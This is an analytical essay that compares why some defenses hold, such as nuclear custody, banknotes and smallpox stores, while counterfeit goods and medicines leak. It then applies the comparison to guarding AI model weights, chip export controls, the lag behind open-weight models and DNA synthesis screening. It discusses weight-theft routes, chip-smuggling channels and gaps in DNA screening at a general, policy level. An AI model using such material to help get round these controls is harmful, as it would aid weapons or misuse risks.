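Counterfeiters copy handbags and pills too, with much more success. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office, estimate the trade in fake goods from customs seizures. Their *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* puts it at $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world imports. Fakes made up 4.7% of EU imports. The world share was 3.3% in 2016, according to the OECD's *Global Trade in Fakes*, but part of the fall since then reflects growing trade in raw materials, which people rarely counterfeit.

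The 2.3% share for counterfeit goods is 23,000 ppm, compared with 14 ppm for counterfeit euro notes. The first figure is a share of value extrapolated from seizures and the second counts detected counterfeits, but this difference in measurement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. Some of the gap is unrelated to verification, because many people who buy a fake handbag know it is fake.

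Medicines are a fairer comparison, since patients want genuine ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries are substandard or falsified (*Substandard and falsified medical products*). Most of these are badly made or degraded, not fake. *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues, 2026) combined 123 studies of 36,069 samples and estimated that 17.9% of the medicines failed, but only 1.2% were falsified.

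Even 1.2% is 12,000 ppm, though the true figure could be higher or lower. Rusatira and colleagues counted samples described only as "poor quality" as substandard, so they may have missed some fakes. Surveys can also overstate the problem by including too many obscure brands. Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues (2024), in *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, bought 1,274 samples of five medicines in Indonesia, and 8.2% failed. When they weighted each brand by its sales, the share fell to 4.4%.

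The Indonesian survey also shows how hard it is to verify a medicine. Every sample contained the correct active ingredient, but the companies licensed to sell the products identified 21 of 578 samples as falsified after the researchers sent them photographs and batch numbers. Price had no relationship to quality, so buyers could not have relied on it. There was also no single issuer to ask, so the researchers contacted 79 companies about five medicines, and 44 supplied the information.

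Banknotes have both a single issuer and features that anyone can check, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Canada's history helps a little by showing that a single issuer is not enough. The Bank of Canada was the only issuer throughout, but counterfeiting still reached 470 ppm when its notes were easy to copy. Even that crisis rate was about one twenty-fifth of the estimated share of falsified medicines in Africa, so good security features can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that banks inspect the same note repeatedly, whereas a patient takes a pill only once.

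In the African data, only 0.5% of antiretrovirals, which treat HIV, failed quality tests, compared with 19.4% of antimalarials. The studies were not matched, but nine of the ten countries with antiretroviral data also had antimalarial data, so weak national regulators can't easily explain the difference. A likely reason is that governments and donors buy most antiretrovirals in bulk from approved manufacturers, while many people buy antimalarials from private shops. If so, a few large buyers who insist on quality can provide some of the protection that a single issuer gives banknotes.

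### Cheap checks and false alarms

The EU has tried to make medicines as easy to check as banknotes. Since February 2019, most prescription packs have carried a code that pharmacies check against linked databases before dispensing. About 3% of early checks produced false alerts, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The organizations behind the system advised pharmacies to dispense the flagged packs anyway, because rejecting them could have caused shortages of up to 2,000 products. They wanted to cut the false-alert rate at least a hundredfold, to about 0.03% or lower.

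Queirós reports in *EMVO and EMVS Update* that the alert rate was down to 0.08% in December 2025. At about 14 billion transactions a year, that is still roughly 11 million alerts annually. If one pack in 100,000 were fake and the system caught every one, about 79 of every 80 alerts would be false. Pharmacists who see that many false alerts may learn to ignore them, as the guards at Y-12 did.

It is unclear how many fakes the system has stopped. A European Commission review, summarized in GMP Compliance's *Report on Trends in the Falsification of Medicines*, found that incomplete use of the system made its effectiveness hard to assess. The review also found that fakes had become harder to get into the legal supply chain and so remained in the illegal one, whose customers bypass the chokepoint at the pharmacy counter.

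Consumer goods have no such counter. About 65% of counterfeit seizures involve small parcels and mail, according to the OECD, and customs officers often have little time to inspect them. OECD/EUIPO note that some declarations describe the contents only as "stuff". Counterfeiters also ship parts and labels separately and assemble the goods near their customers, so the item that crosses the border may not yet be a fake.

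### Two smallpox stores and many other laboratories

Only two laboratories officially keep live smallpox virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a research center in Koltsovo, Russia. With so few sites, WHO can inspect both, and it is supposed to do so every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections since 2009, but VECTOR had none between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspectors who visited Atlanta in spring 2026 found nothing that required immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). *Report on work with live variola virus*, by the CDC's Hutson, explains that a WHO committee also votes each year on all work with the live virus.

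Thousands of laboratories handle other pathogens, and some have had escapes. In 2003 and 2004, the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and the Beijing outbreak spread to people outside the laboratory. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a research site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle nearby.

These viruses differ from smallpox in many ways, so comparing smallpox with its own past is more informative. In the 1970s dozens of laboratories kept the virus. It escaped from one in London in 1973 and probably from another in Birmingham in 1978, and three people died. Other laboratories then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and by about 1984 only two official stores remained. Neither is known to have had an escape since.

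The smaller number of sites could explain this record on its own. If fifty laboratories held the virus throughout the 1970s, two escapes in those 500 laboratory-years would be a rate of 0.4% per laboratory per year. At that rate, two laboratories would have had a 71% chance of no escapes in the 42 years since 1984. The absence of escapes is weak evidence that these two are safer than an average laboratory of the 1970s, although they probably are. Going from fifty sites to two cuts the expected number of escapes by 96% even if no site improves.

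Escapes are accidents, so we can learn little about theft from this comparison. A thief could take a tiny sample and grow more, and the store's inventory might still look complete. Guarding two stores is also enough only if they are the only places to get the virus, and an official list of sites can be wrong. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. That year, three scientists led by the CDC's Inger Damon warned that synthetic biology had made it possible to recreate the virus, according to The Scientist's *Researchers*.

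### Hijacking and other terrorist attacks

A defense can also reduce the attacks it was built to stop while attackers do harm in other ways. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modeled how the number of attacks of each type related to earlier numbers of every type, then estimated how those numbers changed after a new security measure. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

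CrimeSolutions' *Metal detectors and security screenings*, an entry in a US Justice Department database, summarizes a review of five such studies. On average, tighter airport security was followed by about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The combined change was not statistically significant, so the total could have risen or fallen moderately.

Counting attacks also ignores how harmful each one is. In later work, the same two economists estimated that metal detectors led to about twelve fewer hijackings a quarter, but about nine more attacks with casualties at first and twelve more in the long run. Hijackings rarely killed anyone at the time, so total harm may have increased. The size of the shift is uncertain. Enders found that events such as kidnappings replaced hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic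 Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, but the later figures show only about five extra hostage-takings a quarter.

The metal detectors may not have caused the whole increase. Four of the five studies in the review used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are not independent tests. Political conflicts could also have increased other attacks during those years. Most hijackers were not terrorists, and someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba had little reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, also found no support for the idea that stronger security in the United States after September 11 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad.

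Displacement therefore depends on who the attackers are and what else they could do. Sometimes they hardly have to change location. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that security staff turned attackers away from the entrance to Istanbul's main airport in 2016, and that the attackers came back with guns.

### The conditions side by side

The first four defenses in the table have near-perfect records by at least one measure, while the other five leak. The entries are judgments, and several would differ for another country or decade.

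| Defense | Number of targets | Cost of verification | Chokepoint | Number of attackers | Visibility of a breach | Tolerance for false alarms and delay | Speed of change in attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Thousands, at known sites | Low | Guarded storage | Very few | High if staff check | High | Slow |
| Banknotes | Tens of billions, few designs | Very low | Partial: paper, inks, presses | Many, mostly unskilled | Fairly high | Low in shops | Moderate: years |
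| Airliner cockpits | Thousands | Moderate | Checkpoint and cockpit door | Few since 2001 | Immediate | Moderate | Slow, with rare jumps |
| Smallpox stores | Two | Low for people, high for samples | Locked laboratories | Very few, if any | Low for theft | High | Slow so far |
| Consumer goods | Billions, many brands | High | Weak | Many | Low | Very low | Fast |
| Medicines | Billions, many makers | High without pack codes | Partial: licensed pharmacies | Many | Low | Low | Fairly fast |
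| Other pathogen laboratories | Thousands | High for samples | Laboratory doors | Few; mostly accidents | Low until someone falls ill | Moderate | Slow |
| Terrorist attacks other than hijacking | Practically unlimited | High | None in common | Varies widely | Immediate | Low in public places | Fast |
| Drug smuggling | Every border crossing and parcel | High | Weak | Very many | Low | Low | Fast |

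Drug smuggling is the opposite of nuclear custody on every condition compared here, so contrasting the two is a poor test of any single condition. Prisons are a better test. They have walls, a few gates, searches and a single authority in charge, yet drugs get into many of them. Prisoners want the drugs and will pay for them, and some staff can be bribed. Having few entrances is evidently not enough when many people keep trying and insiders help them.

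### Which conditions seem necessary

No condition in the table is present in all four successes and absent from all five leaky cases. A small number of targets is not necessary, because the defense of banknotes succeeds without it. But having few targets makes measures such as inspections, armed guards and a new door on every plane affordable. The comparison of weapons with fissile material also suggests that having few targets helps, but weapons are easier to count as well.

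When one design protects billions of items, easy verification can make up for the large number of targets. Login keys and encryption may be another example. But verification must also produce few false alarms, as the European codes on medicine packs show. People guarding nuclear weapons and smallpox stocks can stop work whenever something looks wrong, and few outsiders notice, but a pharmacy can't do that with patients waiting.

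Every success has at least a partial chokepoint, so of the original three conditions, this one is the most likely to be necessary. It is not sufficient, since pathogen laboratories and prisons also have chokepoints and still leak. A chokepoint also works only with verification, because guards at a gate have to know whom to let through.

Slow change in attack methods may be as important. Canada's color-shifting patch, for instance, protected its notes only until forgers learned to imitate it. The attackers' speed probably matters only relative to the defenders'. Central banks can tolerate new forgery methods every few years because they can replace most of their notes in about the same time.

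### Additional conditions

Having few motivated attackers belongs on the list, at least where the goal is no breaches at all. The three defenses with the fewest breaches all face few serious attackers. Banknotes face many, and their defenses keep counterfeits to a small share of notes, but hundreds of thousands still turn up each year.

But the number of attackers depends partly on the defense, because good locks and long prison sentences discourage people from attacking. Treating the locks and the low number of attackers they produced as separate causes of success would count the locks' deterrent effect twice.

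Visible failures help defenders learn. Hijackings led to screening within a few years, and the Bank of Canada used counts of fake notes to decide which denominations to replace first. But a patient who dies after taking a fake antimalarial may look like an ordinary victim of malaria, so nobody corrects the fault. Visible failures can also inspire imitators, as successful hijackings did, and they come too late to learn from when the first breach does most of the harm. For nuclear weapons, defenders have to learn from near misses and tests instead, so visible failures are useful but not necessary.

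The case is stronger for adding another condition, an authority that can impose burdens on everyone. The FAA made airlines, including foreign ones that flew to the United States, install new cockpit doors. Central banks can withdraw old notes and leave people who accept fakes to bear the loss. Governments had to agree to give up their smallpox stocks before only two stores could remain. In each case someone had the power to create one of the original conditions, even though many of those who bore the burden would have preferred not to.

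Leaky defenses often lack such an authority. WHO's member states postponed reforms to their joint mechanism against falsified medicines in May 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO delays falsified medicine mechanism reform amid health crisis* (2025). Customs services can legally open parcels, but the OECD reports that they usually give counterfeits lower priority than drugs or tax evasion.

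Drug enforcement is the main objection to this argument. Governments have given it high priority and imposed harsh penalties for decades without stopping the trade. An authority therefore seems to matter when it can reduce the number of targets, standardize checks or close a route, and much less when it can only punish people. The long delay over secondary cockpit barriers suggests that it must also be willing to use its power.

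### Few cases, chosen because they succeeded

All these conclusions rest on nine cases compared across seven columns. Even if each column had only two possible entries, there would be 128 combinations, and the nine cases cover at most nine of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Valuable things that exist in small numbers usually belong to governments, which can guard them, impose delays and punish thieves, so the comparison can't show how much each condition contributes.

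Looking only at successes makes it easy to find a pattern by chance. Suppose someone considers twenty irrelevant features, each with an independent 50% chance of being present in any one case. The chance that at least one of them appears in all four successes is

1 − (1 − 1/16)^20,

or about 72%. Requiring the same feature to be absent from all five leaky cases lowers the chance to about 4%. That stricter test would be fairly convincing, but no condition in the table passes it. It is tempting to relax the test by calling a chokepoint "partial" in one row and "weak" in another, especially for someone who already knows which defenses worked.

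Some of the successes might also drop off the list if more people had tried to defeat them. A fairer method would choose defenses by their conditions first and then look up their records. Famous treasures are a natural place to start because they are few, easy to recognize, and kept in guarded buildings. There was only one original football World Cup trophy, yet thieves stole it in London in 1966 and in Rio de Janeiro in 1983. In October 2025, thieves took pieces of the French crown jewels from the Louvre in a few minutes. Having few targets makes strong protection affordable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone pays for it.

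## AI models and chips: whether access can be held at a chokepoint

Like the official smallpox stores, the most capable AI models are few. A small group of companies trains them, on chips that only a few manufacturers can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that governments protect AI much as they protect the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Its plan covers the chips, the weights and the services through which customers use a model. Each could be a chokepoint, but some leaks matter much more than others. An attacker can do little with one smuggled chip but may need only one copy of the weights.

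### Why weights are harder to guard than warheads

An inventory can reveal a stolen warhead but not the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. The owner has to notice the copying or recognize the model when it turns up elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta had no way to get them back.

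A model's file size offers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send that out in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it would take about nine days, which gives the owner time to notice. But a company can't impose such a low limit on the machines that serve its customers. If it sends out a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, at about four bytes each, its ordinary daily traffic is four times the size of the model.

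A warhead can also deter an enemy while it sits in storage for years, but model weights are valuable only in use, so an AI company has to load them onto many chips and let engineers work with them every day. Nuclear custodians struggled to keep weapons both ready and under control, and an AI company constantly has the same problem with its weights.

Even perfect custody of the weights would not stop another developer from training an equally capable model. The developer may be able to save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can be done through an account with the company, without stealing the weights. Controls on uranium and enrichment support the custody of nuclear warheads by making it hard for outsiders to build their own. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over chips.

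### How well companies protect their weights

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

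- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by leading intelligence agencies
- SL5: operations that a leading state treats as a top priority

Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker personally estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few may be starting on SL4. If so, many of them can't yet reliably stop a determined insider, and insiders were behind every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

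Insiders have taken AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The thousands of pages he copied to a personal account described Google's AI chips and data center systems, not model weights. Suppliers are another weak point. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some of its customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data did not include weights either.

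These cases are weak evidence of how often attackers try to steal model weights or how often they succeed. A record with no known thefts is also weaker evidence of security for weights than for warheads, because someone could copy a company's weights without the company knowing.

Even SL5 security could fail under repeated attacks. Suppose that a top-priority operation against a company at SL5 had a 10% chance of success over two years. If outcomes were independent, five successive operations over ten years would have a 41% chance of at least one success. If five companies held equally capable models and each faced the same five operations, the chance would be 93%.

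### Why chips look like a good chokepoint

Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones, most of which come from factories in Taiwan. Training a leading model takes so many of them that a developer needs large data centers, which are hard to hide from satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. They conclude that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licenses, inspections and a record of where each chip is.

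The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The results are the best available evidence on whether this chokepoint can hold, although the rules target a rival state rather than terrorists.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. That global share is roughly 30,000 parts per million (ppm), compared with 14 ppm for counterfeit euro banknotes.

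Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese sellers of restricted chips by the number of chips each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

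The first method depends most on the detection rate, which is a guess. Before any allowance for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

Other estimates overlap with this one, but they share some of its inputs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from that work. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers' claims were true.

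Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this $3.2 billion one, but the gap can't show what was inside the servers.

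### Why the chokepoint leaks

A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Banknotes change hands even more often, but each transaction helps the defense because whoever accepts a fake loses money. The buyer of a smuggled chip, like someone who knowingly buys a fake handbag, gets what they paid for and has no reason to report it.

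*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, among other routes. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard these chips can be to count. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but an Nvidia audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. However, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

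Chinese companies can also generally rent restricted chips abroad instead of importing them, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Most of the renting is legal, but it still weakens the chokepoint.

The controls still have some effect. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese developer with a fixed budget can buy fewer. That may matter in a race between states, but much less to an attacker who needs only a few chips to run a model someone else trained.

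Better tracking could close part of the gap. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 3 milliseconds, including the trip there and back, is at most about 300 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be in Singapore unless someone fakes its identity.

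CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, location checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. Feldgoise still says that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that the realistic goal is to disrupt the large rings. Location checks also can't show who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

### How far open-weight models trail

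An attacker can avoid theft and smuggling by waiting for someone to release the weights of a comparable model. Researchers measure this wait as the time between the release of the best open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored as well.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months between open-weight models and the frontier in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the lag at four months for the first part of 2026. For computer attack skills, the table below includes the results of *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's own cybersecurity index. The most recent figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which Raschka (2026) compared general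 ability on December 3.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

CAISI, the US government's testing center, found a shorter lag for computer attacks than for general ability in one model, although the table might suggest the reverse. It put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, level with a closed model from the previous December on general ability and with one from February on computer attacks. The choice of test evidently changes the measured lag by a couple of months. There is also no clear trend over time, since AISI's estimate had shrunk from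 a range of six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly.

These lags start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that companies may have had the same abilities in private before then, which would make the true lead longer. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have underrated them.

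Open-weight models can also lag far behind on the most dangerous skills even when their average scores are close to those of closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in attack ability that AISI had recorded. Six months later the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though some of those scores rest on only a few tests. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading US models in a joint British and American evaluation and failed at the hardest levels. It suggests distillation as a possible reason.

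A company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers, ban some of them and fix its safeguards. It loses those options permanently when it releases the weights. In recent tests by AISI and CAISI, the safeguards on leading open-weight models generally did little to prevent misuse.

### How fast the cost falls

Abilities also become cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, 60% less than the $15.17 for a closed model of similar ability released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, 98% less than the $12.50 for one released five months earlier. These tasks are probably the easier ones, and AISI used advertised prices, which may not reflect the real cost of computing.

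The hardware needed for a given level of performance falls too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year of their release. Restrictions on data center chips can do little to limit who uses a model that runs on a gaming computer.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

The chokepoint on a given ability fails as soon as someone steals and spreads the model's weights, someone releases an equally capable model, or the attacker becomes able to train one.

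For the third route, let N be the computing power that the first developer needed, S the amount that a smaller group can get, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If S stays the same, the group catches up after

ln(N/S) / ln(g) years.

A group with a thousandth of the original computing power would have to wait about six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or three years if it fell tenfold. AISI's prices are for running models, not training them, so we can't use them to estimate g. But for any plausible value of g, a small group working alone would need years, while the wait for an open release has recently been three to seven months.

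Release is therefore the weakest of the three points at present. A company that improved its security from SL2 to SL5 would protect a model's abilities from the public for only a few months if a competitor then published something similar. (It would still keep rival states from getting the model during those months, which may be worth a great deal.)

The wait would last longer only if every developer able to release such a model held back. If five developers could release one, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back for a year, there would be a 33% chance that all five did. To raise that to 99%, each would need a 99.8% chance of holding back. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict in this respect, because none of the nine states that own them makes them available to everyone.

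### How reliable each strategy has to be

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Chip smuggling into China is therefore not a direct failure of their strategy, although the routes that supply Chinese companies might also supply rogue actors.

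Controlling access to chips can work without near-perfect reliability. If a dangerous training run took 20,000 chips, the controls would succeed as long as no rogue group collected that many, even if thousands leaked to scattered buyers. But once a model can help cause a catastrophe, a single leaked copy of its weights may be enough, so the weights would have to be guarded as reliably as warheads. Every decision about whether to release a comparable model would have to be equally reliable. The evidence on security levels and open-weight lags suggests that AI companies are far from that standard.

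Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries more about a few companies or governments controlling AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues for speeding up technologies that favor defense and that nobody controls centrally, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. His strategy doesn't rely on keeping AI from attackers, so it can survive a leak of model weights. But its defenses must hold against attackers who have capable models, and enough people must adopt them without an authority like the FAA requiring it.

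Buterin still sees a role for controlling chips. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. If smuggled chips made up 3% of the total and escaped the mechanism, a 90% cut would still be possible, but not a 99% cut.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and the short lags support that expectation. They favor a broad range of defenses and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Their strategy relies least on any single defense, because a hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from an attack that gets through.

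For recoverable harms, halving the damage per attack is as good as halving the number of successful attacks, but resilience helps least where one success would do irreversible harm. Defenses facing a thousand serious attempts need a 99.999% stopping rate. If access restrictions stopped 99% of the attempts, the remaining defenses would have to stop 99.9% of the rest, assuming the two work independently. Once anyone can download the model, the remaining defenses must reach 99.999% on their own.

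The two sides also disagree about who gains more from open models. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says the argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

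If Papadatos is right about the hospital, even a chokepoint that only delays access has some value. AISI describes the lag before a comparable open-weight model is released as time for defenders to prepare. If a hospital has six months' warning and starts work on the first day, but needs nine months to upgrade its systems, it is exposed for three months. Delaying the open-weight release by another three months would remove that exposure.

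## Biological misuse: DNA synthesis as a partial chokepoint

Even if anyone can download a capable AI model, a biological attack still takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. For this reason, people often consider biology the AI-enabled threat most like the cases where defenses have succeeded.

Most of the attention has gone to synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence that the customer specifies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by a US think tank, describes a comparison with more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, none of which looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and relatively few companies can make long, accurate pieces of it. An order also shows what the customer wants, whereas an order for pipettes says little about the buyer's intentions.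 (The writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field.)

DNA synthesis is only a partial chokepoint, because people can obtain or alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Synthesis also gets cheaper every year. Building one virus's genome from scratch cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and the same material now costs less than $1,000.

### Checking the order and the customer

A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It also verifies that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Neither check is enough alone, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. Most flagged orders presumably come from people like them.

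Checking sequences is inexpensive, and the software does well in official tests. The US standards agency, NIST, sends suppliers a monthly test that includes 200 sequences they should flag and 200 they should not. By July 2026, the median supplier flagged 96.75% of the sequences it should have flagged, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. If ten attackers each placed one order, and each order had an independent 3.25% chance of getting through, there would be a 28% chance that at least one did. Suppliers also know they are taking this test, and those that don't screen have no reason to take it.

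Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, or 7% to 20% of the price of a typical gene-length order. With AI assistance, the cost fell to $1.18, with similar or better accuracy.

NIST has also placed real orders for fragments of viral genomes, which it uses to develop diagnostic standards. Suppliers asked follow-up questions about nine of the twelve orders and processed the other three without any. The reasons NIST gives include that a supplier recognized it as a legitimate customer and that a supplier did not screen at all, so the three orders do not amount to a 25% failure rate.

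### How much of the market screens

The suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen orders voluntarily. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), estimates that they hold about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened.

Screening coverage looks worse when measured by company instead of by order. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers, though others may screen without advertising it. The number of companies matters more here because an attacker needs only one supplier, however small. The location of suppliers also limits what the United States can do alone. The country has 55% of the market, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), but IFP finds that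 only a quarter of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are there, while a third are in China and 11% are in the European Union.

Suppliers have little private reason to screen orders. Skipping screening saves them money, whereas a cashier who accepts a fake banknote loses its value. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might never trace the DNA to the supplier that made it.

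### What the law requires

In June 2026 IFP wrote that governments had yet to implement mandatory screening. On November 5 the White House issued a national policy that partly mandates it. Anyone who receives federal life science research funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, screen all orders above a minimum length with NIST-verified software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A 2024 framework had relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened.

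The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a later administration could revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening requirements to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. Senator Cotton's office lists several large synthesis companies among the Senate bill's supporters. AEI is largely unpersuaded by the concern that established firms may be seeking regulation to burden smaller rivals, because the market is competitive and cheap screening tools exist. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar rules within the state, but single-state rules are easy to get around, according to The Scientist's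 *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

The EU has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has named mandatory screening a priority. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of one such case, a German supplier that bought a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for US grants.

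### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA. Few are in use today, but IFP expects them to spread and to produce longer sequences. If that happens, a defender who had to monitor a few hundred companies that supply DNA might eventually have to monitor many thousands of machines.

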